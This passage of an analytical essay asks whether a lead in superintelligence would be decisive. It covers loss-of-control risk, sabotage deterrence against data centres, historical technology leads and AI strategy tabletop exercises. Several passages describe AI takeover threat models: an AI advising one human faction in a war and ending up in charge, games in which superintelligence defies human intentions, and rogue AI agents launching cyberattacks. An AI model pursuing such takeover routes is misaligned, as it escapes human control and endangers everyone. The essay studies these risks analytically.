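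They add that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up. But very fast growth would leave developers the least time to notice and correct problems with controlling it. Competition makes this worse by tempting developers to proceed before they are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

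This argument shows that the stakes are high. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the winner is to lose control, so someone who thinks control will be easy can accept all their reasoning and still want to race. For everyone else, the argument makes winning less attractive. For example, a country with a 60 percent chance of winning, and a 70 percent chance of keeping control if it wins, has only a 42 percent chance of getting what it wants.

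Aschenbrenner agrees that control is a serious problem, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a lead of two years rather than two months would let the United States slow down at critical moments, perhaps for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But the leader can't use the same six months both to work on safety and to get further ahead. A six-month pause could take up most or all of a lead of four to nine months, depending on the catch-up time.

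Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that whoever controlled a superintelligence within the winning country would gain immense power at home. This could happen even if the AI did as it was told. A president or company that no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers would be hard to remove, so a democratic country that won the race could stop being democratic.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

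A rival that expects to lose its independence might attack first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals were unaware of what superintelligence would mean, the project stayed secret, or the rivals believed they might still win. Aschenbrenner and others have published the case for dominance, which makes ignorance unlikely, and the required data centres are too big to hide easily. A close race might prevent an attack, but it would also give the leader little chance of dominance.

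Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that believes its rivals will sabotage any attempt at a strategic monopoly has little reason to make one. The rivals have a motive to sabotage the leader whether or not they think it can control its AI, since both a runaway superintelligence and an obedient one would threaten them.

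They describe a series of escalating attacks. A country would begin by spying on AI developers, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not notice the sabotage. If this didn't work, the country could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Building a data centre deep underground would offer some protection, but it would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in.

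The threat works only if a rival can see that the leader is getting close. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this will stay possible, because AI projects would need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and disrupt the work. METR's experience at Anthropic also suggests that dangerous progress could be hard to recognize. Even with internal data and staff interviews, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information, unless it had stolen the company's records.

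Progress may be hard to stop as well as hard to see. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that destroying a data centre doesn't destroy better algorithms, and that developers may eventually be able to train advanced AI on chips spread over many locations. Cyber sabotage may also be less effective than its supporters hope, since even in wartime the countries best at cyberattacks have rarely used them to severely damage a chosen target. If AI makes the leading projects much more secure, missiles could be the only credible threat left, and a mistaken guess about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

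Deterrence also depends on everyone understanding beforehand what would provoke an attack. A government that didn't take superintelligence seriously wouldn't expect an attack over it, and might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of an ordinary war. This understanding is harder to reach for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone knows, because nobody can say in advance which AI system would be advanced enough to provoke an attack.

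Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these objections. They propose that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that would show whether a project was dangerous. The threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to let inspectors in. AI could carry out some of the inspections and report only whether a developer was following the rules, without revealing the developer's secrets. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, which weakens the objection that algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

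Inspections would make deterrence safer, but a country that agrees to them has accepted much of what an arms-control treaty would require. Without inspections, deterrence relies on spying and guesswork. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could still allow more time for safety work, though they can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than an open race would.

Sabotage could prevent a monopoly even if it only delayed the leader. A follower nine months behind could draw level by delaying the leader by nine months, provided that its own research continued at the same pace. But the leader could retaliate against the follower's data centres, and the follower would probably have fewer of them.

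## Evidence from past technological leads and from strategy exercises

Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody has tested whether a lead in it would be decisive, but past technological leads provide indirect evidence. Leads of about five years are the most relevant, because if AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for slightly less than five years.

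### How long earlier leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when different countries first acquired strategic technologies such as nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The table gives the gap between the first and second countries in several such races. Each gap is measured from the first successful test or flight, except for the battleship, where it is measured from entry into service.

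| Technology | First | Second | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
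| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 or February 1962 | 1 or 10 |

Two of the gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and only the 1955 bomb had the two-stage design that made much larger explosions possible. The first American in space flew for 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit. Lags in AI are ambiguous in the same way, so GLM-5.2 could be anywhere from one to eight months behind.

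Countries outside the top two were often much further behind, so a lead of months over the closest rival can be a lead of decades over everyone else. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, and China didn't put a person in space until 2003.

### The American nuclear monopoly

None of these leads let one country dominate the world, but the atomic bomb is the most important case because it was so destructive. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed. The American monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious in western Europe, but it didn't stop him from imposing communist governments across eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

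One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, so building an arsenal took up most of the lead.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers debated whether the United States could have conquered the world anyway. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it, and that the Red Army might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The size of the American arsenal supports the second reader, at least for the first three years.

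The American government also chose not to exploit its nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A third reader pointed out that a government probably wouldn't accept a 50 percent chance of destruction for a 50 percent chance of ruling the world, whereas an AI that didn't mind risk might. The unused monopoly is therefore better evidence of how cautious governments are than of what a lead makes possible. Rivals can't rely on this caution, though, because the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

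KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the project would have found it hard to do so. The atomic scientists tried to influence how their country used the bomb, as Ord (2022) describes in a history of its development, but the government made the decision. A government might similarly take control of an AI company's lead once officials understood what it was worth.

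The American nuclear monopoly ended partly through what Gan calls diffusion. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and would have built a bomb anyway, but probably a year or two later. Hiroshima had also shown every government that a bomb would work.

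### The Spanish conquests

People who think a small force could take over the world often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men and took the Inca capital a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

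The Spanish had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, while the Aztecs and Incas had no iron tools. That was a lead of well over a thousand years, and neither empire had time to close it. For a six-month lead in AI to equal a thousand years of ordinary progress, research would have to go 2,000 times as fast as normal.

Technology also explains only part of the Spanish success. Other readers in the 2014 discussion pointed out that the Spanish took leaders hostage, brought diseases to which they themselves were largely immune, and gained many local allies. Tens of thousands of allies, mostly from the city-state of Tlaxcala, helped Cortés besiege the Aztec capital. He had also taken over hundreds of Spanish soldiers whom the governor of Cuba had sent under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him.

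Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could find human allies too, and that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines robots fighting all of humanity. But on this account, the conquests are evidence that exploiting an enemy's divisions is powerful, and an AI wouldn't necessarily need a large technological lead to do that.

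Cortés and Pizarro are also famous because they led the two most successful Spanish expeditions. Counting all the expeditions would give a much lower estimate of what a few hundred men with better weapons could do. In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons, and only four members of the expedition ever reached Mexico. Spain didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent of Spain throughout the colonial period.

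### The *Dreadnought*

The British battleship *Dreadnought* was faster and had more heavy guns than any battleship before it. Britain gained surprisingly little from its lead of almost three years, because the new ship made all older battleships outdated and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. This let Germany compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a small head start.

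The lead ended because other industrial countries could build similar ships once they decided to. The United States was already planning battleships armed mainly with heavy guns before *Dreadnought* was finished. Britain still had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones when war began in 1914, but that advantage came from building more ships rather than from building the first one.

### Electricity and military power

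In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that AI is more like electricity than like a new battleship. They call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs many other inventions before it reaches its full value. Even the battleship *Dreadnought*'s advantage in battle depended on electricity, since electrical communications and range finders let a ship aim its heavy guns together.

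Electricity took decades to change warfare and manufacturing. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British navy got radio in 1900 and had a patchy global network by 1914. The US Navy had the chance to use radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. In American manufacturing, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories.

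Experts also misjudged the uses of electricity. Many expected electric death rays, which never came, and in 1904 the American naval inventor Bradley Fiske wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out who gained most. In 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in combat, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. When it invaded Germany in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men at the Battle of Tannenberg.

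Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which depended much less on a broad industrial base, to test whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new weapons. Russia came closer to matching Britain in submarines, which suggests that its weak electrical industry was a large part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because submarines used electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for their engines. But that dependence fits the argument, since Russia lost its supplier as soon as the war began.

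Ding extends this argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the countries that spread a new technology most widely rose furthest, even when others had invented more of it. For example, Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine-making skills across its industries.

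This weakens the case for relying on a brief lead in invention, but it doesn't mean that followers always catch up. Ding and Dafoe argue that a country with many engineers and a strong industry can keep its advantage for decades, whereas other scholars had argued that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and narrow military gaps. If Ding and Dafoe are right, American and Chinese factories, power supplies and engineers matter more than which country's best model is six months ahead.

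Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They admit that one case can't establish a general rule and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as being able to act on its own. AI has already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, only about 15 years after the deep-learning breakthroughs they count from. But this is one use, and electricity also had early military uses, such as the telegraph.

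### Whether AI would break the pattern

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody "won" electricity in a way that changed the balance of power. Thomas Edison got rich, and every developed country now has electricity. This point applies to a world in which AI is only as important as electricity, cars or computers, so it doesn't settle what would happen if AI were much more important.

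The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could do research. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, which no single weapon could do.

AI differs from earlier technologies in degree. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. In both cases people still did the thinking, so the supply of skilled people limited how fast these feedback loops could run. AI that replaced the researchers would remove that limit, and no historical case can show what would happen next.

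Faster research wouldn't necessarily bring equally fast adoption. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, progress would be 20 times as fast as normal. Even if armies and factories also changed 20 times as fast, a 40-year delay in adoption like electricity's would still last two years, much longer than the American lead over China.

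Paul Christiano was sceptical in the 2014 discussion. When another reader considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive, Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. The leading companies now start from a much stronger position. Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion a year would have to grow about 1,800-fold to match the world economy.

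Christiano thought AI could still bring decisive power if its abilities grew very fast and took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Governments are now watching the leading companies closely, so complete surprise is less likely than it seemed in 2014, though an unreleased model's abilities could still surprise them.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

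Tabletop exercises let people act out situations that have no historical precedent. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, 8 to 14 people play for about four hours. The organization has run it more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Kokotajlo and colleagues' median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The Project starts the game here because it thinks later events are much harder to predict and expects governments to consider extreme measures only after this point.

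The game begins after the theft, so it can't show whether better security would have preserved the American lead. It tests what players do when the follower has the same model as the leader but must improve it with its own chips and staff.

Most games end with somebody building superintelligence, which doesn't always follow human intentions. Governments sometimes pay too little attention and let the leading company gain power. Every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. The Project hasn't published a count of these endings.

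The share of games that end in world war is not a reliable estimate of the chance of war, because the games aren't random samples of possible futures. Their designers decide how capable the AI is, how many chips each side has and when the story starts. If three of 30 randomly sampled futures ended in world war, the chance of war would be somewhere between about 2 and 27 percent, but the same result in 30 designed games wouldn't support that range. Running 300 games under the same rules would show more precisely how often the game ends in war, but it wouldn't make the result a better forecast.

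The exercise also isn't independent support for *AI 2027*. The Project drew on more than a dozen earlier games when writing the scenario, and later games start partway through it. If the scenario and the games share a wrong assumption about how fast AI improves, playing more games won't reveal it.

Two variants of the game illustrate a plausible point, that a leader can stop a race more easily than a follower can. One player took part in both. In the first, an unusually capable and worried American government led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried country, and the AIs won easily. China had fewer chips and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. It also had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Two games are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo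 thought China could have played more aggressively.

A similar game, *Intelligence Rising*, usually has four teams playing governments and AI companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). After 43 games over four years, its facilitators concluded that AI races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions are based on their impressions of how people played, and the game was designed to teach players about such risks.

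### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are about how a government would decide what to do in a crisis. In the standard form, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours. In many of the exercises, they play senior American officials, led by someone playing the national security adviser. They face two stages of a crisis and recommend what the president should do. The exercises have no winners or losers, so there are no outcomes to count.

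In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the scenario closest to a race, Two Moonshots, six times. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to try to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

The players disagreed about what being first was worth, and this shaped their recommendations. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers wanted to speed up American AI development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

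This suggests that a government could start a dangerous race over an advantage that doesn't exist, or ignore one that does, but it isn't evidence about which players were right. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage.

Smith and colleagues ran a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. A huge cyberattack hits the United States, and about a week later in the game the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the right response to a Chinese attack was incompatible with the right response to a rogue AI. In a close race, officials who guessed wrong could attack a rival that was not responsible.

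RAND has used the same approach for other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people about AI-designed viruses. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

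The players in Two Moonshots also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's claim. Governments and scientists have misjudged their rivals' progress before. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined the project because they feared Germany would get one first, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a full-scale attempt.
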